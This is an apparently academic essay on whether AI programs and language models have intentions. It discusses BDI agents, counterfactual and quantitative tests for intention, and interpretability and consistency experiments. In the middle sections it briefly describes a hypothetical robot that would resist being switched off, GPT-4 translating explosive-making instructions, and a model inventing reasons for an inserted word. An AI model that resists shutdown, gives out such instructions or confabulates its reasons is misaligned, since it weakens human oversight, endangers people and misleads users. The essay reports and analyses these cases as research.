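A program with a rule for dropping goals must also determine how often to check whether the rule applies. In *Introducing The Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) simulated a robot in a changing, unpredictable world to study such questions. They could adjust both the robot and the world, and expected the best strategy to depend on the world.

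Kinny and Georgeff used a simpler version in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). Their agent moved around a grid and scored points by reaching holes, which had different values and appeared and vanished without warning. A *bold* agent carried out its whole plan before deliberating again, while a *cautious* agent reconsidered at every opportunity. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and compared the scores.

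In a slowly changing world, the bold agent did better because its target was usually still there when it arrived, while the cautious agent spent time confirming decisions it had already made. In a fast-changing world, the cautious agent tended to do better because it noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared and could turn to another. The scores also depended on how much the agent could observe and how reliably its actions worked.

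An example with invented figures shows how the trade-off arises. Suppose every hole is ten steps away and a new one is always available. The bold agent plans once and walks ten steps, even if the hole vanishes on the way. The cautious agent plans before every step and abandons a hole once it vanishes. The table gives the average number of holes each agent would reach in the time it takes to walk 1,000 steps. It covers two cases, in which a hole has a 1 percent or a 10 percent chance of vanishing in the time it takes to walk one step.

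| Time needed to plan | Agent | Slow world (1 percent) | Fast world (10 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a step | Bold | 89 | 34 |
| A tenth of a step | Cautious | 86 | 45 |
| A whole step | Bold | 81 | 29 |
| A whole step | Cautious | 45 | 13 |

With quick planning, the bold agent does slightly better than the cautious one in the slow world and much worse in the fast one. With slow planning, the bold agent does better in both, because it takes the equivalent of only 11 steps to reach a hole. The cautious agent takes the equivalent of 20, and by then the hole has often vanished.

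Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that stuck to a plan unless something relevant happened, such as the target vanishing or a nearer hole appearing. These agents did better than simply bold ones. Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, start from the same problem, that an agent with limited computation needs a way to control how much it reasons. Ideally it would reconsider only when doing so would change its intentions. It usually cannot know that without reconsidering, so it has to rely on a sign of change that takes less computation to detect.

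Premise 1 requires an intention to be both stable and responsive to reasons. In these programs the balance between the two is a setting, and researchers can measure how many points a program loses under each setting. Bratman defends people's habits of not reconsidering their decisions on similar grounds, since a habit can be beneficial over time even if it sometimes makes someone miss a better option. The programs count against the strong claim that no program could combine commitment with reconsideration.

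But the Tileworld agents can reconsider very little. They can give up one hole for another, but nothing that happens on the grid could lead them to conclude that holes are not worth reaching. The driver with the seat-belt policy, by contrast, could reconsider whether she cares about the risk, or even whether to drive at all.

### Would the agent have done it anyway?

A programmer can read the list of intentions in a BDI program's memory, but a system that learns its behaviour from data usually has no such list. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) write that BDI frameworks usually treat intention as basic and are hard to combine with statistical learning. They propose a test for intention based on what an agent would have done in other circumstances.

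In the simplest form of the definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would have been at least as good for the agent, had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the garage is worth 20,000 dollars and the insurance pays 50,000, so he gains 30,000 dollars. If the insurer were certain to pay without a fire, he would gain 50,000 dollars by leaving the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to be wrecked without a fire, leaving the garage alone would still gain him nothing, and he would prefer to burn it. He therefore foresees the destruction of the car but does not intend it.

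Dworkin used a similar test when he asked whether the owner of a retaliation device would have to re-aim it if the enemy moved his civilians. Ward and colleagues state theirs for whole policies. Let π be the policy an agent follows, π′ an alternative, and Y a set of outcomes. The main condition is:

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ when Y turns out as it would under π

The test uses a set of outcomes, Y, because one outcome may not be enough to explain an action. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, look good to her friends and save tax, and she would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. If she were guaranteed all three without giving, she would have no reason to give, so she intends all three. Y must also be as small as possible. The charity sends Alice a newsletter too, but Y excludes it because the other three outcomes are enough to explain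 her giving.

The definition also covers the means to a goal. A robot fetching coffee intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and resist being switched off, because it could skip any of these steps if someone guaranteed that step's result. The intention to resist being switched off is troubling because it can arise without anyone giving the robot a goal of staying on.

Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of the first definition for systems whose beliefs and goals are unknown. Researchers guarantee an outcome in advance and watch whether the system changes its behaviour. The two versions give the same answers if the system always chooses the best policy and switches only when it gains by switching.

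They apply it to other researchers' experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One program had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it carried on to the end of the level, so it had not intended to collect the coin. Another program, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it had the coin, so by this test it did intend to get the coin.

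Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user asked about chewing aspirin during a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical attention. In another trial, they gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but carried on when the user said "apple" instead.

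In a less successful trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions at first, or that the mention of C-4 changed how it balanced being helpful against avoiding harm. The second explanation is a problem for the method because a sentence added to guarantee an outcome can also change a language model's goals. The trials were also demonstrations with only a few prompts, so they cannot show how often the test gives a sensible answer.

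Even a thermostat passes the behavioural test. If a neighbour's heating warms the room, the thermostat turns its own heating off, so by this test it had intended the room to be warm. The electronic lock fails because its bolt moves when the sensor trips, even if a guard has already secured the door. Ward and colleagues accept that the test covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it is more suitable for systems that more closely resemble rational agents.

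Their definition concerns the intention *with which* an agent acts, which they distinguish from an intention for the future. They claim it also captures commitment, because an agent that chooses a policy also chooses its later actions. But a program that stored a plan overnight and one that worked out the same actions again each minute could give identical results, so the test does not show whether anything inside a program kept it from reconsidering its plan.

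### Intention by degrees

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, measures evidence of intention on a scale. His doctoral thesis uses *Markov decision processes*, models in which an agent chooses an action in each state of the world and fixed probabilities determine which state comes next. For any outcome, he calculates three probabilities:

- P_max, the chance of the outcome if the agent does all it can to bring it about
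- P_min, the chance if it does all it can to avoid it
- P, the chance under the policy it actually follows

The difference P_max − P_min is the agent's *agency*, meaning how much its choices affect the outcome. The *intention quotient* is (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min). If a car could raise the chance of a collision to 90 percent or lower it to 10 percent, and its policy gives a 70 percent chance, its agency is 0.8 and its intention quotient is 0.75. Over a series of states, Cano Córdoba averages the quotients, giving more weight to states where the agent has more agency.

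He tests the measure on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road after a parked truck has blocked its view. He requires an agency of at least 0.5 for any verdict, and counts a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it. For the original collision, the quotient is 0.73 but the agency is only 0.18, because by then the car can do little to change the outcome. He therefore varies how slippery the road is, how careful the pedestrian is and whether the truck is there. With 20 variations added, the average quotient rises to 0.84 and the average agency to 0.50, enough to count as evidence that the car meant to hit the pedestrian.

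Cano Córdoba had programmed this car to hit the pedestrian whenever possible. A reckless car that ignored the pedestrian scored 0.53 after 100 scenes, so it got no verdict, while a cautious one scored 0.14. Since he designed all three cars, the results show only that the measure can recover what a programmer built into a car. He notes that a proper validation would compare the measure's results with people's judgements.

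When the intention quotient is calculated from a single scene, it can treat a side effect as intended. If Bob's fire is certain to destroy Alice's car, his policy makes that outcome as likely as it could be, so the quotient for destroying the car is 1. Ward and colleagues' test gives a better answer in this case. The quotient does better when the scenes vary, because it falls if Alice parks elsewhere and Bob doesn't go and burn her car there, though he could. However, Ward and colleagues' test can't directly represent a reckless driver as falling between a murderous one and a careful one.

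Cano Córdoba also defines commitment, which requires the agent's intention quotient to stay high, from some point on, for as long as the goal is neither almost out of reach nor almost certain. He describes this as a quantitative counterpart of Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal. He reports that critics have called Cohen and Levesque's logic convoluted, but later versions keep the same core idea.

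Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, credits BDI research with showing that an agent needs lasting commitments, but argues that a standing intention does not determine when the agent should act on it. His example is an assistant program that receives a critical warning from its user's workplace, a batch of messages about a school event and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. The program may have a standing goal relevant to each, but it should not interrupt the user three times. Dias Ferreira proposes an extra stage in which the program evaluates the situation against its commitments, authority and uncertainty, then acts, asks, waits or does nothing.

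This matters for conditional responses because the lock has no such stage and closes whenever the sensor trips. A person who intends to leave if a rival arrives can judge that this is the wrong moment, perhaps because a friend has just burst into tears. But Dias Ferreira works for Wyrde AI, the company named on the paper, and he reports no experiments. The proposal describes what a program would need but does not show that one can meet those needs well.

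### Whether a list called "intentions" contains any

Suppose a programmer renames the delivery robot's list of intentions "list 7". The robot still delivers the parcel exactly as before. If the name makes no difference, critics may ask why anyone should think the list ever contained intentions. Bridewell similarly cautions that the word "intention" has a thinner sense in these programs, and Ward and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan's warning against describing AI systems with words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends".

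A functionalist can agree that the name is irrelevant, since the entries' causal role is what matters. If the programmer empties the list, the robot stops looking for a ramp, accepts the trip across the street and leaves the parcel undelivered. The entry had made the robot reject rival plans and search for means, and on this view that makes it an intention. Unlike Lewis's unused military plans, the entry controlled what the robot did.

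The reply is weaker if "role" means only outward behaviour. Cano Córdoba discusses a car whose camera misreads 30 km/h speed limits as 80. The car speeds up in every low-speed area, and he calls this "functionally equivalent" to intentional speeding. That may be a sensible way to hold a manufacturer responsible, but it is a poor guide to intention, because a human driver who made the same mistake would intend to keep to the limit. To judge this case correctly, a functionalist has to consider how the car uses its internal record of the speed limit, and Cano Córdoba accepts that his method cannot identify an agent's beliefs. BDI programs are easier to judge because their designers can inspect the entries and trace their effects.

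Keshet would still object that playing the same causal role as an intention does not give the entry any meaning for the robot. The robot's "Room 12" is connected to the room in a way that a thermometer's reading is not, because the program can read the number on a door, detect that it is the wrong room and correct its route. Whether that is enough for meaning depends on whether functionalism is true of minds in general, which cannot be settled by studying a planning program. The objection works against arguments that rely only on the word "intention", but not against the argument from what the entry does.

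### What the programs lack on each account

On Bratman's account, these programs come close to having intentions, but the robot can reconsider only for the kinds of reason its designers allowed for. A person would put down a leaking parcel even if she had never thought about parcels leaking. The program's filter also enforces consistency automatically, whereas a person can break Bratman's norm of consistency, notice and correct herself.

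The robot's program can answer Anscombe's question "Why?" more fully than the lock can. It records which goal each step serves, so it can report that the robot is on the ramp to reach the third floor, and is going there to deliver a parcel. It selected the steps for these reasons. But Anscombe's agent can answer because she knows what she is doing, and it is doubtful that a program that prints a stored record knows anything in that sense.

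Some of the robot's entries can serve as the favourable attitude and the belief in Davidson's earlier account, and Cohen and Levesque's condition about belief excludes some of the wrong causal paths. It is harder to find in the robot anything like the all-out judgement Davidson later required, which here would be that delivering the parcel is desirable. A designer could give each delivery a numerical value for the program to compare, but these values would reflect what someone else thought worth doing. This objection leads to the broader claim that a machine's purposes belong to its designer or user.

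Dennett's account has the weakest requirements for intention. People can predict where the robot will go, and what it will do when the lift fails, by supposing that it wants to deliver the parcel. This method fails when the parcel leaks, so the rational pattern in the robot's behaviour is real but covers few situations.

Premises 2 and 3 raise the most difficulty for these programs. A BDI program can register a failed delivery and try again, as people who care about a failure often do, but the robot is no worse off if the parcel never arrives. The robot also has little opportunity to act against an intention it still holds, as Paul does when he accepts another drink, because the stored intention selects its next step. If it rolls the wrong way, the likely explanation is a slipping wheel or a mistake in the code.

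## A language model that picks a rhyme before it writes the line

A language model has no list of intentions like the delivery robot's. It writes text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and a separate step picks one, often partly at random, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "His hunger was like a", for example, the model might give "starving" 40 percent and "hungry" 20 percent. In the first stage of its training, the model only had to predict the next token in existing text. Neither this training nor the procedure for writing requires it to settle in advance how a line will end, so it could write a rhyming line without choosing the rhyme until it reaches the last word.

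The word "programmed" also fits a language model less well than it fits the lock. An engineer wrote the lock's rule, but nobody wrote a rule that a language model should follow "grab it" with a line about a rabbit. Engineers wrote a training procedure that adjusted a huge collection of numbers, the model's weights, until the model's guesses were good. After training, the weights fix the probabilities the model gives in response to any text, so the model is still a conditional response in one sense, even though nobody chose what the response would be.

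This makes it harder to explain what happens in a model as a derived intention. The user who asked for a couplet wanted a rhyme, but neither she nor the company that trained the model wanted this line to end in "rabbit".

### "Rabbit" before the line begins

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They gave it the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

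A model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so the researchers trained a second system to imitate part of the model using 30 million *features*. A feature is a unit that tends to be active in connection with something recognisable, such as a word or a topic. They used this system to trace which features had contributed to a given word. Because the imitation is imperfect, they tested their conclusions by strengthening or weakening features in the original model and seeing what it wrote.

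Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise. The end of "grab it" had activated features for words with a similar sound, and these had activated the two candidates. The "rabbit" features then helped produce "rabbit" six words later, as well as "like" in the middle of the line, apparently because a comparison is a natural way to lead up to the word.

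When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the earlier words to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also suppress both candidates and insert a feature for "green" from another poem, which made "green" a likely ending even though it does not rhyme with "grab it". This change affected the ending only when they made it at the line-break token.

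To test how reliable the effect was, Lindsey and colleagues inserted "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word in 70 percent of cases. One line they print as a success ends in "a timid hare", so the "rabbit" feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

The study is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a line's ending, but poor evidence of how often it does. The 70 percent figure measures how well an inserted plan controls the line, not how often the model plans on its own. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the second system may have had no feature for the planned word. The researchers also say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published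 examples are successes.

### Changing the rhyme in 23 models

Outsiders could not repeat that experiment, because they cannot inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku's internals and the method requires a lot of resources. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a simpler method on 23 public models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They distinguish two parts of planning. *Forward planning* means forming an early state that encodes something about a later word, as when "rabbit" features are active at the line break. *Backward planning* means using that state to produce the words in between, such as "like".

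For each of ten groups of rhyming words, they had another model write 105 first lines. They then calculated how a model's internal activity differed between lines ending in one sound and lines ending in another:

change = 1.5 × (average activity for the new rhyme − average activity for the old rhyme)

They added this change to the model's activity at only one token, near the end of the first line. After the line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", one of Google's Gemma models normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With a change towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. The clear exceptions were two of the models that rhymed worst to begin with.

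Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words in a line led up to the rhyme, or whether a model had written the same line as before and swapped only the last word. They removed the first line of the poem and the final word of the second, then had the model finish what was left. One model had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick". If the earlier words led up to that rhyme, the model should complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with a word that rhymes with "brick" more often than chance, even without seeing the first line. All the models beat chance on this test. Lines written under a changed rhyme led to the new sound about as reliably as ordinary lines led to the original one.

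The researchers found a similar effect in answers to questions. When they pushed the models from "eye" towards "heart" at the question mark, all 23 used "an" less and "a" more, before either noun had appeared. Choosing the right article requires looking only a word or so ahead, which is much easier than composing a line around its rhyme, but the result shows that the effect also occurs outside poetry.

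Maar and colleagues, who presented their results at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, call this kind of planning a "universal mechanism". That is a strong phrase for results from two tasks and four families of models, especially since they found weaker planning in smaller models. It is also unclear what the rhyme experiments changed. In most of the models, the change worked well only at the last word of the first line, usually in the early stages of processing, so it may have altered the model's record of how that word sounded. Someone who misheard "wing" as "white" would also write a line ending in "light", but she would have a mistaken belief about the first line as well as a plan for the second.

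The evidence is clearer in one Gemma model, where the researchers could make the change at the line break. They traced its effect largely to two components that draw information from the first line's last word and the line break throughout the second line. In four couplets, restoring the original activity everywhere except in these two components preserved between 59 and 93 percent of the change's effect on which continuation the model favoured. So this model keeps information about the rhyme at the end of the first line and uses it while producing the second.

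### Asking a model whether it meant a word

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model that has something like a plan can tell when its output departs from that plan. He gave the model a sentence and filled in its reply himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn he asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

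A model could reach this answer in two ways. It could reread the conversation and work out that "bread" was an unlikely reply, as any observer could. Or it could consult the internal activity that came before the reply and find nothing there about bread. To tell these apart, Lindsey inserted a pattern of activity representing "bread" at a point before the reply. The text of the conversation stayed the same, so a model that relied only on rereading should still have called the word an accident. Instead, Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it had meant to say "bread", and made up a reason the word had come to mind.

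Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and measured how often a model called the word accidental. Inserting the matching concept lowered that rate significantly, but only in a range of layers around the middle of the model. (A layer is one stage in the processing of each token.) Inserting the concept after the reply, while the model was reading the question, had no similar effect. Lindsey also checked that the models could still copy out the original sentence, in case the inserted activity had overwritten it.

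He tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1, along with versions trained not to refuse requests. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable of the nine, and many of the others showed a weaker effect. These comparisons use the layer and insertion strength that worked best for each model, so they show what is possible under favourable conditions. The scoring was also generous when a model first claimed the word and then backed away, as Opus 4.1 did with "bread", because such a trial did not count as an apology.

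In a related experiment, Lindsey told models that he might insert a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the inserted concept about 20 percent of the time, again at the best layer and strength. The production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion. He stresses that failures of introspection "remain the norm", that he used only a few wordings of each prompt, and that models never encounter inserted activity in ordinary use. The inserted pattern may also mean more to the model than the single word he intended. He ran the experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they don't show how often newer models detect insertions.

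Models sometimes invent reasons when asked Anscombe's question "Why?". Opus 4.1 gave a reason for "bread", although the real explanation was Lindsey's intervention. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. But inside the model, one process had estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. People invent reasons too, and a hypnotised person might explain an implanted intention just as readily. Still, these models' answers to "Why?" are weak evidence that they know their reasons, even when they are right about whether they meant a word.

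### Directing the line or predicting it

The philosopher Iwan Williams, of the University of Copenhagen, has asked how closely states like the "rabbit" features resemble intentions. In *Iwan Williams*, an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, he describes five marks of an intention: it directs behaviour, can concern the distant future, can be abstract, supports planning, and involves commitment. He does not offer these as an agreed definition, and he thinks a state could have only some of them. None of the five is about emotion, so a state could have them all without satisfying premise 2.

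The first mark is direction of fit. A "rabbit" state could guide the line, like the shopper's list in Anscombe's example, or only forecast it, which would make it more like the detective's list. The experiments seem to suggest that it guides the line, since changing the state changed the line, whereas a friend's forecast that Paul will leave the party doesn't make him leave.

But this comparison is less decisive for a language model, because its predictions become its output. If the model predicts that the next word of a poem is "rabbit", the next word probably will be "rabbit". A prediction about the end of the line could also shape the words leading up to it, and changing that prediction would change the line. So a state isn't directive just because it causes the output.

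Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model can infer what sort of agent probably produced a text, including what that agent was trying to communicate, and that this representation can then influence the model's output much as an intention influences a person's. On his view, "rabbit" might be the model's estimate of what a poet would be aiming at, and that estimate would also guide what the model writes. A novelist who writes a murderer's letter also represents someone else's intentions. She doesn't intend to kill anyone, but she does intend to write the letter. So even if the model is representing a poet's aim, it could also have its own aim of writing the line.

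Williams suggests that the answer may depend on what the state is *for*. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. In the first stage of training, a model only predicts text. If it acquired its "rabbit" features because they helped it predict other people's poems, their power to direct its own poems may be a side effect. If later training rewarded the model for the text it generated, directing that text could have become part of what the features are for. Some language models might therefore have directive states in this fuller sense while others do not. Maar and colleagues found that planning was stronger in models with further training in following instructions. We would expect this if Williams's suggestion is right, but those models also rhymed better, so the finding does not confirm it.

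He adds that a model can have the same feature for a coming rhyme both when it reads a prompt and when it writes. While it reads, it produces nothing, so the feature can only help it interpret the prompt. Once it starts to write, the feature can direct what it writes.

Lindsey's experiment shows that some models consult an earlier state when they judge whether a word was theirs, but not that the state would have produced the word. When the reply didn't match the earlier state, the model treated the reply as the error, as a shopper with the wrong item corrects the basket. This isn't enough to tell a shopper from a detective, because a detective would also be surprised by an item he had not expected, and the question let the model answer only that it had meant the word or that the word was an accident.

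In 2026 researchers also looked for goals inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved towards a goal location in simple grid worlds. They could recover a rough map of the model's position and the goal's from its internal activity. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, and many apparent failures came from errors in the map. This helps to separate bad information from bad planning, a distinction also needed for the car that misreads speed limits. But a map that includes the goal's location is closer to a belief than to an intention, since a model could represent where the goal is without being settled on going there.

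### How much of a plan it is

Williams thinks the case for planning is fairly strong. The state representing a rhyme with "it" activates particular words that fit the rhyme, and "rabbit" then favours a comparison that leads up to it. A person fills in one of Bratman's partial plans in a similar way. The couplet counts against premise 4, that a programmed response does none of what an intention does for a person. A state that the model formed in advance guided what it did next, and nobody had written the plan or a library of plans for the model to choose from.

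On Bratman's account, an intention should also filter out options that conflict with it, and the evidence that the model does this is weaker. When the researchers inserted "green", the model usually wrote a line ending in "green", whether or not it rhymed. A poet set on writing a rhyming couplet would reject a word that didn't rhyme, however vividly it came to mind. But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers could make the inserted activity as strong as they liked, and strong enough interference with a poet's brain might also make her write "green".

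The marks that concern distance in time and abstraction are matters of degree. A plan that covers seven words is very short compared with an intention to retire at 65. On abstraction, Williams discusses *function vectors*, patterns of activity that make a model perform a general task. Inserting the one for opposites while a model processes "common" can make it answer "rare". Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that these patterns are less general than they seemed, because the pattern for a task in open-ended questions is almost unrelated to the one for the same task in multiple-choice questions. A person who intends to give the opposite of a word has the same intention in both formats.

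### Two rhymes at once

Williams thinks the resemblance is weakest when it comes to commitment. A person can want to holiday in both Denmark and Thailand, but she makes a mistake if she intends to spend the same week in each. At the line break, the model's features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active, and both could influence the words that followed. In his illustration, the poem might end in "rabbit" seven times out of ten and in another word the other three. He concludes that the model's states bias it towards an outcome without committing it to one.

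The random choice of tokens is not the main reason to doubt that the model has settled on a rhyme at the line break. A user can have the model take the most probable token every time, as Lindsey and colleagues did for the original couplet, and it will then reliably write "rabbit". But "habit" would still be active at the line break, so the model would not have settled on either word there. A random process can also end in full commitment, as when a person decides by tossing a coin and accepts the result.

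A better reply is that Williams is looking for commitment at the wrong level. A poet with both "rabbit" and "habit" in mind doesn't yet intend to write either, but she already intends to end the line with a rhyme, and either word would do that. The model's states at the line break could be similar, with the rhyme settled and the word still open. Maar and colleagues' results fit this description, because they changed the rhyming sound rather than a particular word. The "green" lines count against the description to the extent that they are a fair test.

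As for commitment over time, the model's state is extremely stable in one respect. In models of this type, later tokens can draw on the activity at the line break but cannot change it, so the record of "rabbit" stays the same until the line is finished. Only the record is stable in this way, though, and the model may stop following it at any point. If a chance choice of words makes "rabbit" awkward, the probabilities shift towards another word. That shift could look like a sensible change of plan, but it could equally be drift.

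Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that matching a model's internal states to categories such as belief and intention is too fragile a method unless researchers ground it in behaviour. The objection has some force here, because "rabbit" features at a line break could belong to a plan, a forecast or a mere association, and researchers need further experiments to tell which.

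One such experiment could test commitment by putting an obstacle in the model's way. A researcher could let the model begin its second line, replace the next few words with ones that make it hard to end on "rabbit", and record how the line ends over many trials. A poet who was set on "rabbit" would still try to end on it, but would give it up if she saw that another rhyme was now better. If the model did the same across many obstacles, the case for commitment would be much stronger. If it carried on with whatever was most likely after the new words and often lost the rhyme, Williams's description of a bias would fit better.

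## A language model that says what it will do

A language model can easily write "I will check the figures tomorrow." When a colleague writes this, she has usually decided to check them and will probably do so without another message. When a model writes it, the program around the model largely determines whether anything is settled.

In the simplest chat program, the model computes only while it is producing a reply. Nothing starts it again in the morning, so the figures stay unchecked unless Paul returns to the conversation. If he returns and asks about them, the model receives the whole text again, including its own promise, and may check them then. The promise lasts from one day to the next because it is written in that text.

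If the program includes a calendar, however, the model can add the entry "9 am: check the figures", and a timer will start it again at nine with that entry in its input. The entry then settles what the model will do, just as the delivery robot's stored goal controlled what it did next.

A promise about tomorrow is hard to test in a language model that stops running before then. The claim "I have thought of a number" is easier to test because it implies that the number is already fixed, so researchers can ask questions whose answers depend on it.

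### Thinking of a number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and keep it secret. After a reply confirming that the model had done so, they asked whether the number was, for example, 7. They ran 200 separate conversations for each of the ten numbers.

To see what honest answers would look like, imagine a woman who picks 7 in 60 percent of games and 3 in the rest. She says yes to 7 in 60 percent of the games in which someone asks about it, and yes to 3 in 40 percent. She never says yes to any other number, so the percentages add up to 100. The total is the same however she picks, provided she picks before she hears the question and answers truthfully:

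P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05. GPT-4.1's total was zero, meaning it denied each of the ten numbers in turn. Three models came close to 1, but at least one of them seems to have done so by luck. When the researchers changed the range, the total for a 2024 version of GPT-4o fell from 2.18 with three numbers to zero with thirty.

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly questioned models about the same choice. A model secretly picked one of ten numbers or ten objects and answered yes-or-no questions from a second model. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy what it had picked, so the question never appeared in the game itself. They tested GPT-4o, Seed-1.6, DeepSeek-v3.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In every set-up for which they report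 a figure, the pick changed during at least 94 percent of games. GPT-4o's pick changed on 43 percent of turns with numbers and 23 percent with objects, although an automated judge found no contradiction in its visible answers. In the researchers' illustration, the pick changes from an Arctic bear to a panda, and every answer is true of both animals.

Luo and colleagues call this drift, which implies that the model had picked something to begin with. Their results fit equally well with a model that picks nothing and works out a plausible answer from the conversation each time someone asks. Random sampling did not cause the changes in most of these tests, because the researchers turned it off wherever they could. When they trained one open model, Qwen-2.5-14B, to keep its answer stable, changes fell from 37 to 14 percent of turns, but 95 percent of games still contained at least one.

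Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o play a longer game, in which it thought of an object and answered up to 250 questions, such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. It avoided contradicting itself in 13.5 percent of games. They attribute the contradictions to the lack of a stable hidden object. But when they told the model its object at every step, it succeeded in only 21 percent of games, and adding the correct rankings of weight, size and so on raised this only to 27.5 percent. Most of the contradictions must therefore have another cause, such as mistakes in comparing objects.

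### Hangman, with and without notes

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about what is missing. The model played the host, who thinks of a word while a player guesses its letters. The researchers let a simple program guess letters for four turns and then split the conversation into branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked whether it was a specific word, using five candidates that all fitted the clues. The model passed only if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the other four.

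The experiment included 50 games for each combination of model and set-up. Where the model could keep notes, it recorded its goals, important facts and conclusions in a short text that the player could not see.

| What carries over between turns | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the visible conversation | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Notes that the model updates when it chooses | 50% | 72% | 12% | 78% |
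| Notes that the program has it rewrite every turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| All the model's private reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |

These models reason privately before they reply, so they could choose a word on the first turn. Chat programs usually discard this reasoning afterwards, including the word. Four existing memory systems for agents did not help, because they store what the participants have said and the model had not said the word.

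Notes worked less well in a second task, in which the model played a patient with a secret illness for a medical student to diagnose. With notes rewritten every turn, Qwen3 32B was consistent in only 18 percent of runs, and without notes it often revealed the illness.

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model without private memory must fail. Suppose the clues leave "cat" and "cab" as possible words, and the player guesses T. The host must say yes if its word is "cat" and no if it is "cab". But a model that works only from the visible conversation has the same input in both cases, so its reply cannot be right in both.

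The proof rules out only a model that might have chosen either word after the same conversation, which is less than the paper's title suggests. A model that always chose "cat" could play perfectly without any memory, because it could choose "cat" again on every turn. The activity behind the word "rabbit" also stays available until the end of the line, and activity from an earlier turn could carry a secret word in the same way. So a bare model could in principle settle on a word and keep to it, though the scores in the table's first row show that these four rarely do.

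Baldelli and colleagues found the same failure in the chat versions of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newest systems in these studies date from late 2025, and later products may keep more of a model's reasoning between turns.

An older test, described in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (2023), gave a model several continuations of a text, including its own, the original text and some by other models, and asked which one it would produce. Longer continuations, which contain more clues, helped GPT-4 but not the four GPT-3 models. Someone who means to end a letter with "yours faithfully" knows how it will end without needing clues from her own style. A model that needs such clues is in the position of Anscombe's detective, even when it guesses correctly.

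### What a finished task shows about persistence

By 2026, companies were putting language models inside programs that run them repeatedly, give them tools such as a code editor, and often keep a task list in a file. People call the combination an *agent*. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes coding agents that divide a large job into parts, write and test code across many files, and try something else when a plan fails. Such an agent often writes a list of steps and then follows it.

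This is good evidence of some of the functions Bratman gives to intentions. The goal lasts through many steps and setbacks, and it directs the search for means. The agents also handle far more varied problems than the delivery robot, without being given a library of plans. If premise 4 means that no programmed system keeps a goal and plans around it, these agents refute it.

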